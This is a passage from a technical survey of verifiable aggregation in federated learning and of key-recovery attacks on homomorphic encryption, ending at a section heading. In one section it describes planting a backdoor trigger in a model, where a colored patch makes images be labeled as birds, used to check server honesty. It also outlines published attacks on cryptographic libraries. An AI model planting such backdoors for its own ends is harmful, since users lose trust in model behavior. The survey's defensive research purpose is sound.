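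2. The server announces the total $X$ of the private numbers and the total $R$ of the blinding numbers. The clients can send their blinding numbers through secure aggregation too, so the server learns only their total.
3. Anyone who wants to check the result multiplies the commitments and tests whether

$$\prod_i c_i = g^X h^R$$

The product is 74 × 52 × 22 = 84,656, which leaves a remainder of 18. With the correct totals, $X = 49$ and $R = 10$, $2^{49} \times 3^{10}$ also leaves 18, so the check passes. With a false total of $X = 60$, the right-hand side leaves 100 and the check fails.

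In an example this small, the server could cheat by also changing $R$: it could try all 100 possibilities and find that 60 passes with a blinding total of 91. Real systems use numbers so large that no ordinary computer could find a second pair that works. A powerful quantum computer could, but Lesaignoux and colleagues note that the attacker would need it during the round. Even a quantum computer could not recover the private numbers from the commitments later, because each commitment fits every possible number.

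For a whole update with $d$ parameters, the client uses a separate public number $g_j$ for each parameter:

$$c_i = h^{r_i} \prod_{j=1}^{d} g_j^{x_{i,j}}$$

The result is a single short value, however large the model is. But the client has to do one exponentiation for every parameter, which accounts for most of the computation.

### Who has to check, and what

The check works only if everyone uses the same complete list of commitments. If the server passes the commitments from client to client, it can remove C's commitment along with C's number. A and B would then multiply 74 by 52 and find that the product matches a total of 42.

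Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore have clients post signed commitments on a public board that nobody can delete from. Each signature covers the round number, so the server can't reuse an old commitment. Every valid commitment that arrives before the deadline must appear in the check.

The check also protects clients only if someone honest runs it. If anyone can run it using public information, one honest auditor may be enough for all the clients. If it needs a secret that only clients hold, at least one honest client has to run it and be able to warn the others.

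Even a correct total does not guarantee a correct model. Suppose one parameter of the current model is 100 and the rule is to add the average of the three clients' numbers. The new value should be 100 + 49/3, or about 116.3. The server could publish the correct total of 49, pass the check, and then send out a model with the parameter set to 120, as if the total had been 60. Clients can prevent this by applying the verified total to the old model themselves.

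They can't do so if they never receive the old model, or if the server's update rule depends on information that only the server has. In these cases the check is useless, because the server can ignore the number it confirms. The check also achieves little if only the server's owner will use the model. The main safeguard then is the owner's interest in a correct result, which Sedimo and colleagues rely on.

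### The flaw in VeriFL and its repair

VeriFL, an early scheme of this kind, had the same weakness as the simple fingerprints. Clients hid their fingerprints inside commitments but had to reveal them later to check the total. An attacker could then guess a client's update if it had only a few possible values. *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"* (Guo, 2022) dates the discovery of this flaw in the security proof to May 20, 2022. Guo published a repair that August.

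In the repaired version, clients fingerprint their masked updates. They first commit to the secret seeds of their masks, then send the masked updates and the fingerprints. The server publishes the masked total, which the clients can check against the fingerprints. The clients reveal the information needed to remove the remaining masks only after that. A fingerprint of a masked update doesn't help anyone guess the update, because the random mask makes every value equally likely. The early commitments stop dishonest clients from changing their masks after seeing the total.

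The repaired protocol withstands a malicious server that colludes with a limited number of clients. For example, with 100 clients and a threshold of 70 for rebuilding secrets, it is secure if fewer than 40 clients collude with the server. Guo also notes that the protocol cannot prevent clients from sending harmful updates, attackers from drawing conclusions from a correct total, or a client from sending numbers so large that the total wraps around.

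VeriFL can also check several rounds at once. This saves work, but a false total may then influence several rounds of training before anyone notices.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation with Public Verifiability Against Internal Adversaries* (Palazzo, Dekker and colleagues, 2024) mentions two other verifiable aggregation schemes that needed security fixes and describes flaws in two more. In one of the latter, a malicious client could help the server create valid signatures for arbitrary totals. These problems are a reason to be careful with new schemes that few outsiders have examined.

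### The cost of a check, and clients that help the server

The client's calculation can be far slower than secure aggregation. In e-SeaFL, clients mask their updates, and a few assisting nodes help the server remove the combined mask. Each client also sends a commitment made with a secret number that the clients share but the server does not know. The server multiplies the commitments and returns the product with the total, and each client uses the secret to check whether the two match.

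For an update with 16,000 parameters, masking and signing took a client 4.8 milliseconds, while computing the commitment took 2.6 minutes, over 30,000 times as long. Behnia and colleagues attribute this mostly to unoptimized code and expect known techniques to reduce the time. At the measured speed, computing the commitment for a million parameters would take about 2.7 hours per round. Checking the total requires a calculation of similar size. The commitment adds only 64 bytes to each client's message, and the server needed at most 21 milliseconds to combine the commitments from 1,000 clients.

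Behnia and colleagues report the 2.6 minutes needed to protect against false totals separately from their main speed comparisons, in which clients need only milliseconds. Even the version they label as secure against malicious parties does not include this time, because that label refers to privacy.

The shared secret is also a weakness. Palazzo and colleagues explain that in several earlier schemes, a single client could give such a secret to the server, which could then alter valid signatures to match a false total. Behnia and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the server does not collude with clients. That is a strong assumption for a service with thousands of users, because the server's operator could sign up as a client.

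Karakoç, Küpçü and Önen, in *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning*, compare eight earlier single-server schemes. They list three that prevent the server from forging the total, and only one of those, EIFFeL, also copes with clients that drop out. They propose a series of protocols called FULLSA:

- FULLSA1 hides updates from a semi-honest server and checks that clients' numbers lie within permitted ranges.
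- FULLSA2 adds protection against a server that otherwise follows the rules but lies about the total.
- FULLSA3 is for a fully malicious server and uses zero-knowledge proofs for the range checks.

In FULLSA2 and FULLSA3, each client attaches an authentication tag to every number it sends. The server multiplies the tags, and anyone with the verification key can test whether the product matches the announced total. The clients need a trusted party or a separate secure computation to create some of the keys.

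Palazzo and colleagues' objection seems to apply to FULLSA too. Its tags use a secret value that all clients share and the server must not learn. A malicious client could give this value to the server, even though FULLSA3 is meant for a setting in which the server and clients may both be malicious.

Palazzo and colleagues' own scheme, mPVAS, avoids the problem by splitting the secret. To withstand 30 malicious clients, it requires 31 clients to work together on every signature, so no group of 30 can forge one. Anyone can check the result in a time that does not grow with the number of clients. However, each client needs help from 30 others in every round, and a trusted party has to distribute the keys at the start.

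### Proving that the server excluded the right updates

A server that filters out suspicious updates can have a legitimate reason to ignore some clients, so checking the total is not enough. Lesaignoux and colleagues have the server prove that it followed a published rule.

Each client scales its update to a standard length and publishes commitments to each parameter and to the original length. The server receives the actual numbers and adds them up. It then calculates the cosine similarity between each client's update and the sum, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The server averages the updates whose cosine similarity reaches a public threshold and discards the rest.

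The server records each decision as a hidden 1 or 0. If it excludes C in the running example, the hidden values are 1, 1 and 0, and the average is

$$\frac{1 \times 12 + 1 \times 30 + 0 \times 7}{1 + 1 + 0} = 21$$

Zero-knowledge proofs show that the server calculated the similarities correctly, applied the threshold to every client and averaged exactly the updates that passed. The proofs do not reveal which clients the server excluded, or how many. This secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to learn how much it can manipulate an update before the filter rejects it.

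Lesaignoux and colleagues had to use a simple filter to keep the proofs manageable. They tested it on three datasets against six kinds of attack, with malicious clients making up 10–40% of the total. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points compared with training without an attack. With their previous filter, which is too complicated to prove efficiently, it fell by 1.8 points, so making the filter verifiable lowered accuracy by only another 0.9 points.

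The amount of computation depends on the size of the model and the number of clients. Lesaignoux and colleagues give these estimates for one round.

| Clients | Parameters | Producing the proofs | Checking the proofs | Checking the clients' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 108 s | 9 s | 17 s |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 147 s | 86 s | 168 s |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 359 s | 84 s | 168 s |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s | 1,682 s |

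The last column covers an optional step that matters if the server might accept a badly formed update from a client it colludes with. With this step, a verifier would need 42 minutes per round in the largest case.

These times are estimated from operation counts, not measured in a full run. One of them looks too low, because with 100 clients, a model ten times as large raises the proving time by only about a third, although most of the work should grow with the model. A prototype produced and checked proofs within minutes at the sizes tested, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes.

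The table also leaves out traffic. A commitment of this type takes about 33 bytes, so 1,000 clients with a million parameters each would post roughly 33 GB per round, and a verifier would have to download all of it.

The scheme's largest limitation is that the server sees every client's update. The scheme ensures a correct result but gives up the privacy that secure aggregation provides. It suits institutions that are willing to show the server their updates but want proof that it applies the same rule to every update.

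### Planting a test in the model

Qin and colleagues let a client check whether the server included its update without using cryptographic proofs. In each round, one client secretly trains its update to give the model an unusual behavior, such as labeling any picture with a certain small colored patch as a bird. The client strengthens this signal so that it survives averaging with the other updates. When the new model arrives, the client tests it on pictures with the patch. If the model gives the planted answer at least 70% of the time, the client concludes that the server included its update.

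This technique is normally an attack, known as a backdoor, and attackers want it to last. Qin and colleagues instead rely on further training to erase it. After the last round, each institution also trains its own copy of the model on unmarked data to remove any traces.

The clients take turns in a secret order. The server doesn't know whose turn it is, and secure aggregation hides which update contains the test. If the server leaves out a random fraction $\rho$ of the clients in each of $k$ rounds, the chance of catching it at least once is

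$$P = 1 - (1 - \rho)^k$$

If the server leaves out a tenth of the clients each round, the chance of detecting it is 10% after one round, 65% after ten and more than 99.99% after 100. A server that always ignores the same client is easier to catch, because every client gets its turn. With ten clients, it would be caught within ten rounds if the test works. But a server that leaves out one of ten clients in a single round has a 90% chance of going undetected.

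In experiments with three image datasets, the planted answer appeared in more than 70% of tests when the server was honest and in about 10% when it left out the testing client. The final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary federated learning.

The test is also much faster than LightVeriFL, a cryptographic scheme based on fingerprints and commitments. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, it took 1.03 seconds per round, compared with 1,934 seconds for LightVeriFL. But LightVeriFL checks the whole total, while the planted test shows only that one client's update had a noticeable effect. A server could include every update, add a harmful change of its own and still pass, as long as the planted behavior survived.

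The test also has practical drawbacks. The strengthened signal resembles an attack, so a filter against malicious clients might remove it. Only the testing client knows the secret pattern, so the others can't easily tell a real alarm from a false one.

However, the test examines the finished model, not just an announced total, so it can detect a server that publishes the correct sum but leaves a client's update out of the model.

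### Dropped clients and weighted sums

A practical check has to work when clients drop out. If C drops out after publishing its commitment, the others must leave 22 out of the product, or a correct total of 42 will fail the check. The scheme must also remove C's masks or keys from the result. In FULLSA, the remaining clients jointly create an encrypted zero for each missing client, and the server checks that it is zero so that nobody can insert another number.

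Weighted sums are easy if each client knows its own weight. A hospital with 90 examples can multiply its update by 90 and send the number 90 as an extra entry. Dividing the summed updates by the summed counts then gives the weighted average, and an ordinary commitment covers both the update and the count. Weights that depend on a comparison between clients are harder. Lesaignoux and colleagues offer an option that gives more weight to updates closer to the sum. They estimate that it would add less than 30 seconds to the proving time for 1,000 clients, and less than a second to the checking time.

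| Scheme | Can the server see single updates? | Can clients drop out? | Can weights depend on other clients' updates? | Does the check hold if some clients help the server? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired VeriFL | No | Yes | No | Yes, up to a limit |
| e-SeaFL | No | Yes | No | No |
| FULLSA3 | No | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| mPVAS | No | With an extension | No | Yes, up to a limit |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | Yes | Probably, but untested | Yes | Yes, with input checks |
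| Qin and colleagues | No, with secure aggregation | Not addressed | No | Not addressed |

In *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025) found no system that covered weighted sums, dropouts and filtering in one verifiable record. They propose one but have not built it. Lesaignoux and colleagues have since combined filtering with weights, but deliberately did not protect updates from the server. Filtering requires many comparisons, which take a lot of computation when the server can't read the numbers it is comparing.

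## Can a server learn secrets by returning wrong ciphertexts?

It can, if it can see how the clients respond. A server without the key can't decrypt anything, but the clients decrypt what it sends them, and their response to a wrong ciphertext can reveal something about the key. A server that recovers the whole key can read every update encrypted with it, including those from earlier rounds.

Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023) explain in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that nearly all applications of fully homomorphic encryption assume an honest-but-curious server. A server that breaks this assumption threatens the privacy of the data as well as the correctness of the result. An honest operator's server poses the same threat if an intruder takes it over.

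### How decryption can leak the key

In simplified form, a BFV or CKKS ciphertext is a pair $(a, b)$ with

$$b = a \cdot s + \Delta m + e$$

Here $s$ is the secret key, $a$ is random and public, and $\Delta m + e$ is the scaled message plus a small error, as before. The key holder subtracts $a \cdot s$ from $b$ and divides the result by $\Delta$.

In a properly made ciphertext, the key cancels out because $b$ contains exactly the amount that decryption subtracts. If a server sends a ciphertext whose two halves don't match, part of the key can remain in the decrypted result. In *vFHE*, Knabenhans, Viand and colleagues (2024) describe an older scheme in which one malformed ciphertext decrypts to the secret key itself.

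A client could easily recognize that ciphertext, but others look ordinary. Clients usually give the server evaluation keys to help it compute, and these are encryptions of the secret key or of values derived from it. If the server returns one of these encryptions, clients can't tell from its content that they should refuse to decrypt it, as Proposition 1 of the HE-OFT paper implies.

Subtler attacks exploit the limit on the errors that BFV's rounding can correct. A malicious server can prepare a ciphertext whose error exceeds this limit for some secret keys but not others. The client then gets a right or wrong result depending on its key, and a server that learns whether the result was right can rule out some possible keys. With enough such results, the server can recover the whole key.

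### Full decryption oracles and reaction oracles

A decryption oracle is any behavior by a key holder that lets an attacker learn something about what a chosen ciphertext decrypts to. A full oracle reveals the decrypted value. For example, an app might decrypt a street address that a server computed for it, then request a map of that address from a public service. If the server's operator can see the request, the operator learns the address. Knabenhans and colleagues consider full oracles uncommon in practice.

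A reaction oracle reveals only how the client behaves, and it arises much more easily. Knabenhans and colleagues give the example of a contact-tracing app, which has to behave differently when it detects a contact. Another example is a client that asks the server to repeat a calculation because the result was nonsense. If the client doesn't ask, the server learns that decryption probably worked. In training, a client that receives a useless model might complain, leave or send an unusual next update.

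The server may learn only one yes-or-no answer from a single reaction, but most modern schemes pack many values into each ciphertext, so it may need very few queries. The main limit is how clearly the server can observe the reaction. Researchers have developed practical key-recovery attacks against all the major schemes.

Careful design can make a client's reactions harder to observe, but a client can't hide them all and still act on the results. Even a server that follows the rules can learn from these reactions. If a client requests a calculation that accumulates too much error, decryption may fail in a way that depends on the key, and the client's response can reveal the failure.

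### Security against chosen plaintexts

The standard guarantee for homomorphic encryption is security against chosen-plaintext attacks, or IND-CPA. It is defined by a game in which the attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance. The attacker may encrypt any number of other messages and compute on the ciphertexts, but it never sees a decryption. A scheme can therefore satisfy the definition even if its decrypted results would reveal the key to an attacker who saw them.

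This is enough when the server sees only ciphertexts and learns nothing about what they decrypt to. But *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2026) points out that the clients are in a different position. In threshold decryption, they see results decrypted with a joint key that none of them is supposed to know.

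The guarantee also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. BFV and CKKS rely on a lattice problem called Ring Learning with Errors, or Ring-LWE. A much faster way to solve it would weaken the encryption even if the server behaved honestly.

### A guarantee that allows for observed results

*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) proposed a stronger security definition, IND-CPA^D, in which the attacker can also see some decrypted results. The attacker submits pairs of messages, and a hidden coin toss decides whether it receives encryptions of the first or the second message in every pair. It can then choose calculations to run on the ciphertexts, but it may see a decrypted result only if both sets of messages should give the same answer.

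For example, an attacker might submit the pairs (12, 30) and (30, 12), and ask for the sum of the two ciphertexts. Whichever way the coin fell, the sum should be 42, so the attacker may see it. This seems harmless, because for any calculation $f$ an exact scheme should satisfy

$$\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Eval}(f, \mathrm{Enc}(m))) = f(m)$$

The attacker already knows $m$ and $f$, so it could have worked out $f(m)$ without help.

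CKKS returns something like 42.05 instead. With a scaling factor of 100, the attacker learns that the error is 5. The key is then the only unknown in the equation for $b$, and the attacker can find it by solving ordinary linear equations. The attacker has only watched a correct calculation and seen its result, without altering anything.

Li and Micciancio tested this on the CKKS versions in HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE, four widely used software libraries. For most settings, the attack recovered the key in all 100 runs. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, mostly for ordinary encryption and computation. The settings nominally offered more than 256 bits of security, so longer keys would not have prevented the attack.

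They also describe a risk to hospitals that upload encrypted patient records to a shared service. An investigator at one hospital might legitimately request a statistic, recover the key from the decrypted answer and then decrypt every hospital's records. The investigator would need access to the ciphertexts as well as the answer.

### Why exact and threshold schemes were also vulnerable

Li and Micciancio believed that exact schemes such as BFV were safe because rounding removes the error from the result. Cheon, Choe and colleagues later showed in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* that this is true only if wrong decryptions are so rare that no attacker can expect to see one. Most libraries allowed more failures than that to save time and space. The failure rate was about one in a trillion in some, and about one in 131,000 in Concrete-python, a tool for programs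 that use the exact scheme TFHE.

A decryption failure shows that the error in the ciphertext has crossed the rounding limit. An attacker can request a valid calculation that makes the error grow, and the point at which decryption fails indicates how large the original error was. In *On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes*, Checri, Sirdey and colleagues used this to recover keys from several libraries.

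| Library and schemes | Decryptions observed | Time to recover the key |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL (BFV, BGV) | 0.66–0.93 million | 52 seconds to 3 minutes |
| OpenFHE (BFV, BGV) | 1.7–6.6 million | 18 to 76 minutes |
| Lattigo (BFV) | 0.27–3.1 million | 46 seconds to 52 minutes |
| TFHElib (TFHE) | 0.13–0.22 million | Under half a second |
| HElib (BGV) | – | Not recovered |

HElib resisted the attack because it tracks the estimated error and does not decrypt when the error is too large. Checri and colleagues leave open whether a modified attack could still weaken HElib's security.

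Cheon and colleagues broke OpenFHE's default version of BFV, but only simulated a less practical attack on the default settings of TFHE-rs, another library. The simulated attack needed 256 failures, and a single processor thread would take around 300 years to produce just one. An attacker with 77,000 threads would therefore need about a year.

Threshold schemes are especially exposed because everyone who helps decrypt sees the result. For protection, each participant usually adds random noise to its contribution. The default noise in the Lattigo library was no larger than the error in a newly encrypted message, and Checri and colleagues recovered the key despite it. They concluded that even the far larger fixed amount suggested in the library's examples would only slow the attack.

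### What the libraries changed

Li and Micciancio warned the developers in October 2020, before publishing their attack. Some developers told users not to reveal decrypted results, and others changed their software. PALISADE added random noise to CKKS results, and the original attack no longer worked on the new versions of PALISADE and HElib. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes PALISADE's change and says that exact schemes are unaffected, but the later attacks disproved that claim.

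In a follow-up paper, *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, Li, Micciancio and colleagues showed how to choose enough noise to meet the stronger definition. OpenFHE, the successor to PALISADE, adopted their approach but based the amount of noise on the average error a calculation would produce. An attacker can choose data and calculations that produce a larger error. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues did this in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* and recovered an OpenFHE key from a single shared result. They recommend basing the noise on the largest possible error. Microsoft's SEAL instead does not allow users to share decrypted results.

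### Who sees decrypted results during training

In ordinary federated learning with homomorphic encryption, the clients see a decrypted model after every round because they need it for the next one, but the server doesn't need to see it. In a later paper, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues trace the habit of giving the total to the server back to early protocols for sensor networks, where the sensors never received the result. Withholding the total from the server removes one source of information only until someone publishes the model. Checri and colleagues note that after publication the server has both the ciphertexts and the corresponding decrypted values.

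An attacker in training is in a weaker position than the attacker in the IND-CPA^D game, who knows all the messages. A client doesn't know the other clients' updates, so it can't find the error by subtracting the correct sum from the decrypted one. Training also produces far fewer decrypted results than the millions in some of the tests. However, *Unveiling the (in)Security of Threshold FHE-Based Federated Learning* (Bendoukha, Sirdey and colleagues, 2025) showed that either the server or a single client could still recover the key in federated learning. The attack has so little effect on the progress of training and the quality of the final model that the other clients would be unlikely to notice it.

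*Silenzio* (Sander and Eisenbarth, 2025) avoids most of this exposure during training. It is designed for a single data owner, who encrypts the data once and has no further contact with the cloud server while it trains a small neural network. Since the owner decrypts nothing until the end, the server cannot observe the owner's reactions during training. Sander and Eisenbarth note that HETAL, an earlier system, sends the client the model's outputs on test data after every pass through the training data so that the client can decide when to stop.

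*Silenzio* assumes a semi-honest server and can't detect deviations from the protocol. Its encryption offers only the standard IND-CPA guarantee, so Sander and Eisenbarth warn the owner not to share the decrypted model or its predictions with third parties, because this could leak the secret key. A company that uses the model only internally could follow this advice, but it would seriously restrict a hospital that wants to publish its model or give other hospitals access to it. The owner could also reveal information without sharing the model, for example by ordering a second training run because the first one produced nonsense.

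Largillier, Paygambar and colleagues (2026) describe a system for several clients that train together in *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics*. They tested it on handwritten characters and on classifying breast cancers from genetic data. In each round, the server averages the clients' encrypted models, and a large enough group of clients decrypts the average. They assume that the server is honest but curious and that participants don't collude. To protect against attacks based on decrypted results, they add noise during decryption and replace the joint key every round.

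The MOSAIC-FL paper cites *On Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Synchronized Decryptors* (Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé, 2026) for the weakness that the new keys address. That study covers schemes in which the group of decrypting clients is known in advance. If different groups decrypt with the same key, an attacker may be able to combine their contributions, cancel the added noise and recover the clients' key shares. In MOSAIC-FL, the group can consist of whichever clients are ready first, so it may change from round to round. With new keys, combining contributions from different rounds doesn't help the attacker.

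The protection also depends on how much noise the clients add. Largillier and colleagues say that they add enough to meet the stronger definition, but their formal description of decryption uses the same small noise as encryption. This may be a simplification. If the software did the same, it would add about as much noise as Lattigo's default, which did not stop the attack by Checri and colleagues.

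### The cost of added noise

The usual defense against these attacks is noise flooding, which hides the error in a ciphertext under much larger random noise. Suppose the error is either 5 or 6, and the client adds a random whole number from 0 to 999,999. Both errors then produce almost the same range of results, so an observer can tell them apart only if the result falls at one end of the range, which happens about one time in a million.

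The client also has to guard against repeated requests. If it adds new noise every time it decrypts the same ciphertext, an attacker can average the results to remove most of the noise. Li and Micciancio suggested always using the same noise for the same ciphertext, but Guo, Nabokov and colleagues found an attack that defeats this defense too.

As with HE-OFT, strong flooding requires longer ciphertexts. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues estimate that this can easily double the data that clients send. For BFV with five decrypting parties, Checri and colleagues found that strong flooding made multiplying ciphertexts take 1.1 to 4.3 times as long as with OpenFHE's usual settings, depending on how many multiplications in a row the system had to support.

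Checri and colleagues expected the noise to make threshold CKKS results too imprecise to be useful. But Morona-Mínguez and colleagues found that CKKS performed about as well as BFV for averaging once they had adjusted the scaling factor. Their finding matters more for federated learning, which mostly needs sums and averages.

Some newer designs reduce noise or traffic but rely on other assumptions. In the later design by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, each client encrypts with its own key, and the clients cancel the errors during decryption instead of hiding them. The added noise can then be as small as ordinary encryption noise. But the scheme only computes averages, and its security proof assumes that the server follows the protocol. *Threshold FHE with Short Decryption Shares without a Semi-trusted Server* (Okada and Takagi, 2026) describes an earlier scheme in which a server shortens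 the ciphertexts before the clients decrypt them. This saves traffic, but the clients have to trust the server to some extent.

Noise flooding is also of limited use against a malicious server. Clients choose the amount of noise to cover the errors that a permitted calculation could produce, but a malicious server can create larger errors. The noise also doesn't hide the message, so if a server sends the clients an encryption of one client's update instead of the average, they will decrypt that update with only slight inaccuracies.

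HElib refuses to decrypt when the estimated error is too large, but this approach has a similar limit. The software that performs the calculation also estimates the error, so a malicious server running that software could report a false estimate. To make failures rare enough in OpenFHE's version of BFV, Checri and colleagues needed settings under which multiplications took up to 3.9 times as long.

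### Fewer decryptions and new keys

Clients can also limit how many results they decrypt with one key. This is a minor restriction if they only need a final answer, but federated learning normally needs a decrypted model in every round. No limit is safe for all schemes. Li and Micciancio proved that for any number $k$, some approximate schemes are secure for $k$ decrypted results and completely insecure for $k + 1$. A single decrypted result was enough to make OpenFHE's version of CKKS insecure.

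Replacing the key every round prevents an attacker from combining information across rounds. An attacker who still recovers a key can read only the updates from that round. Largillier and colleagues call the extra work negligible compared with training and communication. This is plausible for a system that only averages models, but systems that do more with encrypted data need more keys. HE-OFT's clients, for example, would have to regenerate 8.7 GiB of bootstrapping keys every round.

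Even with new keys, clients can still decrypt a wrong ciphertext within a round. Encryption schemes that stay secure after an attacker has had access to a decryption oracle would offer broader protection, but Viand and colleagues report that many of these schemes are too inefficient to use or depend on even stronger cryptographic tools. It is more practical for clients to decrypt a ciphertext only after the server has proved that it computed the ciphertext correctly.

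## What does it cost to prove that a server computed correctly on ciphertexts?

The overhead of a proof depends mostly on what the server computes. Proving a sum can take about as long as the encrypted addition itself, while proving one bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext for further computation, can take tens of thousands of times as long as doing it. To make the result checkable, the client can attach authentication tags that the server processes together with the data, or the server can attach a short proof to its result.

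### Tags that survive the computation

A homomorphic authentication tag lets a client check a result that the server computed from the client's data. The client tags its inputs, the server performs the same computation on the data and the tags, and the client uses a secret key to check that the final tag matches the final result. Any change to the data invalidates an ordinary tag, so a client using one would reject an honest sum as well as a false one. Viand and colleagues sort the known designs by when the client makes the tag.

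- **After encryption.** The tag covers the ciphertext, so it doesn't need to hide anything. But it has to survive everything the server does to the ciphertext, including the steps that keep noise under control. The design they describe supports only one multiplication in a row.
- **Alongside encryption.** The client makes the tag from the unencrypted number and sends it next to the ciphertext. The tag must then hide the number and support the same operations as the encryption. Nobody has shown how to make such tags work with the noise-control steps of fast modern schemes.
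- **Before encryption.** The client tags the number and encrypts both together. Noise control doesn't change the encrypted content, so the tag survives it. In an early version, checking the tag took as much work as the original computation, and a later one limited the number of multiplications in a row. Chatel and colleagues then produced the first practical version for arbitrary computations.

Replication encoding, one of the methods by Chatel and colleagues, hides test values among copies of the real data. Suppose a client wants the server to compute $3x + 5$ for $x = 12$. It encrypts 12 in two secret positions of one ciphertext and the test values 4 and 9 in the other two. An honest server returns 41 twice, along with 17 and 32, which the client has calculated in advance. To get a false answer accepted, the server would have to change both copies of 41 in the same way and leave the test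 results unchanged. If it guesses the positions, it has a one in six chance of being right. With 80 positions, half of them for tests, the chance falls to about one in $10^{23}$.

Tags suit a single data owner who hires a server. Only someone with the secret key can make a valid tag, so the server can't contribute inputs of its own, such as the parameters of a model it owns. With several clients, all of them would have to share the key, and any of them could leak it to the server, as in the schemes for sums that Palazzo and colleagues criticized. None of the tag schemes in the comparison by Viand and colleagues supported approximate encryption such as CKKS.

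### The attack on cheap tags

In their 2024 vFHE study, Knabenhans and colleagues timed several kinds of check on the same task, a logistic regression prediction, which computes a weighted sum of 512 input values and converts it into a probability. Tags, for which they used software by Chatel and colleagues, added far less work for the server than general-purpose proofs did.

Cheon and Jang (2025), in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, broke both of Chatel and colleagues' methods. For replication encoding, they showed that the server can extract the positions of the real data from the input ciphertexts in encrypted form, and use them to alter the result in a way that the tests don't cover. If the scheme is fully homomorphic, the forgery succeeds every time against both methods, and the work grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

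Cheon and Jang also attacked vADDG, a protocol that uses a similar check when a server applies a secret function to a client's hidden input. Its designers had proposed settings for 80-bit security, so an attacker should need about $2^{80}$, or $10^{24}$, attempts. Cheon and Jang found that these settings provide at most 10 bits, or about a thousand attempts.

A malicious server can therefore evade the low-overhead check in the vFHE study. The study also concluded that tags could protect a single data owner's secret key, because a server without valid tags couldn't get the client to accept a malformed ciphertext. That protection fails too if the server can forge tags. The attacks don't rule out every possible tag, but they are a reason to ask how long other researchers have examined a scheme before relying on its low overhead.

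### How a short proof can cover a long computation

In the other approach, the server produces a succinct proof, which is much shorter than the computation and much quicker to check. Cryptographers call these proofs SNARKs or SNARGs, and a zero-knowledge version also hides the server's own inputs.

Many succinct proofs rely on testing an equation at a random point. Suppose a server claims that $(x + 2)(x + 3) = x^2 + 5x + 6$. A client can pick $x = 10$ and check that both sides equal 156. If the server had claimed $x^2 + 5x + 7$, the right side would be 157. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so if the client picks $x$ at random from a range far larger than $d$, a false claim will almost certainly fail. A proof system turns a computation into polynomial equations and tests them this way, with extra steps that commit the server to its intermediate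 values before it knows the test point.

Proofs cover more situations than tags, including those where the server uses inputs of its own, even secret ones. If anyone can check the proof without a key, one proof can serve all the clients. Otherwise the server has to make a separate proof for each. Proofs can in principle cover computations of any depth (the number of multiplications in a row), but deep computations take a lot of computing to prove.

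### Translating encrypted arithmetic into a proof

A modern ciphertext consists of polynomials, usually with at least 8,192 coefficients each, and the server calculates with these coefficients modulo a number $q$. Most proof systems calculate modulo a different number $p$, typically a prime of about 254 bits. The encryption scheme and the proof system each need a particular kind of modulus to be secure and fast, so designers can rarely use the same one for both.

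The server therefore has to prove every wraparound separately. Suppose the encryption works modulo 100 and the server multiplies 57 by 68. The product is 3,876, which wraps around to 76. In the proof, the server supplies the quotient 38 and the remainder 76, and shows that

$$57 \times 68 = 38 \times 100 + 76$$

But the proof system's arithmetic also wraps around, say at 10,007. A dishonest server could claim a remainder of 5 and a quotient of 4,742. Then $4{,}742 \times 100 + 5 = 474{,}205$, which also leaves 3,876 when divided by 10,007, so the false equation passes. To prevent this, the server must also prove that the remainder is between 0 and 99 and that the quotient is no larger than 98. These two range proofs take much more work than the multiplication.

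Knabenhans and colleagues reduced this overhead by postponing the wraparound. If the encryption uses 60-bit numbers, four multiplications fit into the proof system's 254 bits before the server has to wrap the result around, so it needs only a quarter as many range proofs. Splitting each number into two 30-bit parts halves the remaining overhead.

Rounding causes similar trouble. Multiplying two CKKS ciphertexts produces one with three parts instead of two. The server shortens it with a procedure called key switching, then divides by a constant and rounds to bring the scaling factor back down. Neither step consists only of additions and multiplications. *Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2025) presents what it describes as the first practical solution for CKKS. The server supplies the quotients and remainders, and the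 proof confirms that they fit the equations and lie in the right range. The paper also adapts CKKS so that the proof can work directly with the scheme's polynomials. This made an encrypted multiplication only about 18% slower, at 8.5 milliseconds instead of 7.2, before counting the proof. The paper lists efficient proofs of bootstrapping for its system as an open question.

Bootstrapping consists of many such steps. In a common format for proofs, each constraint is an equation with one multiplication. Knabenhans and colleagues counted 1.5 billion constraints for a single bootstrapping in the TFHE scheme and 2.6 billion in a related scheme, FHEW. Over 70% came from the number-theoretic transform, a fast method for multiplying polynomials. One transform takes about 180,000 constraints, but their figures imply that a TFHE bootstrapping uses around 6,000 transforms. They noted that typical proof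 systems can't handle so many constraints, for example because they run out of memory.

### Measured costs

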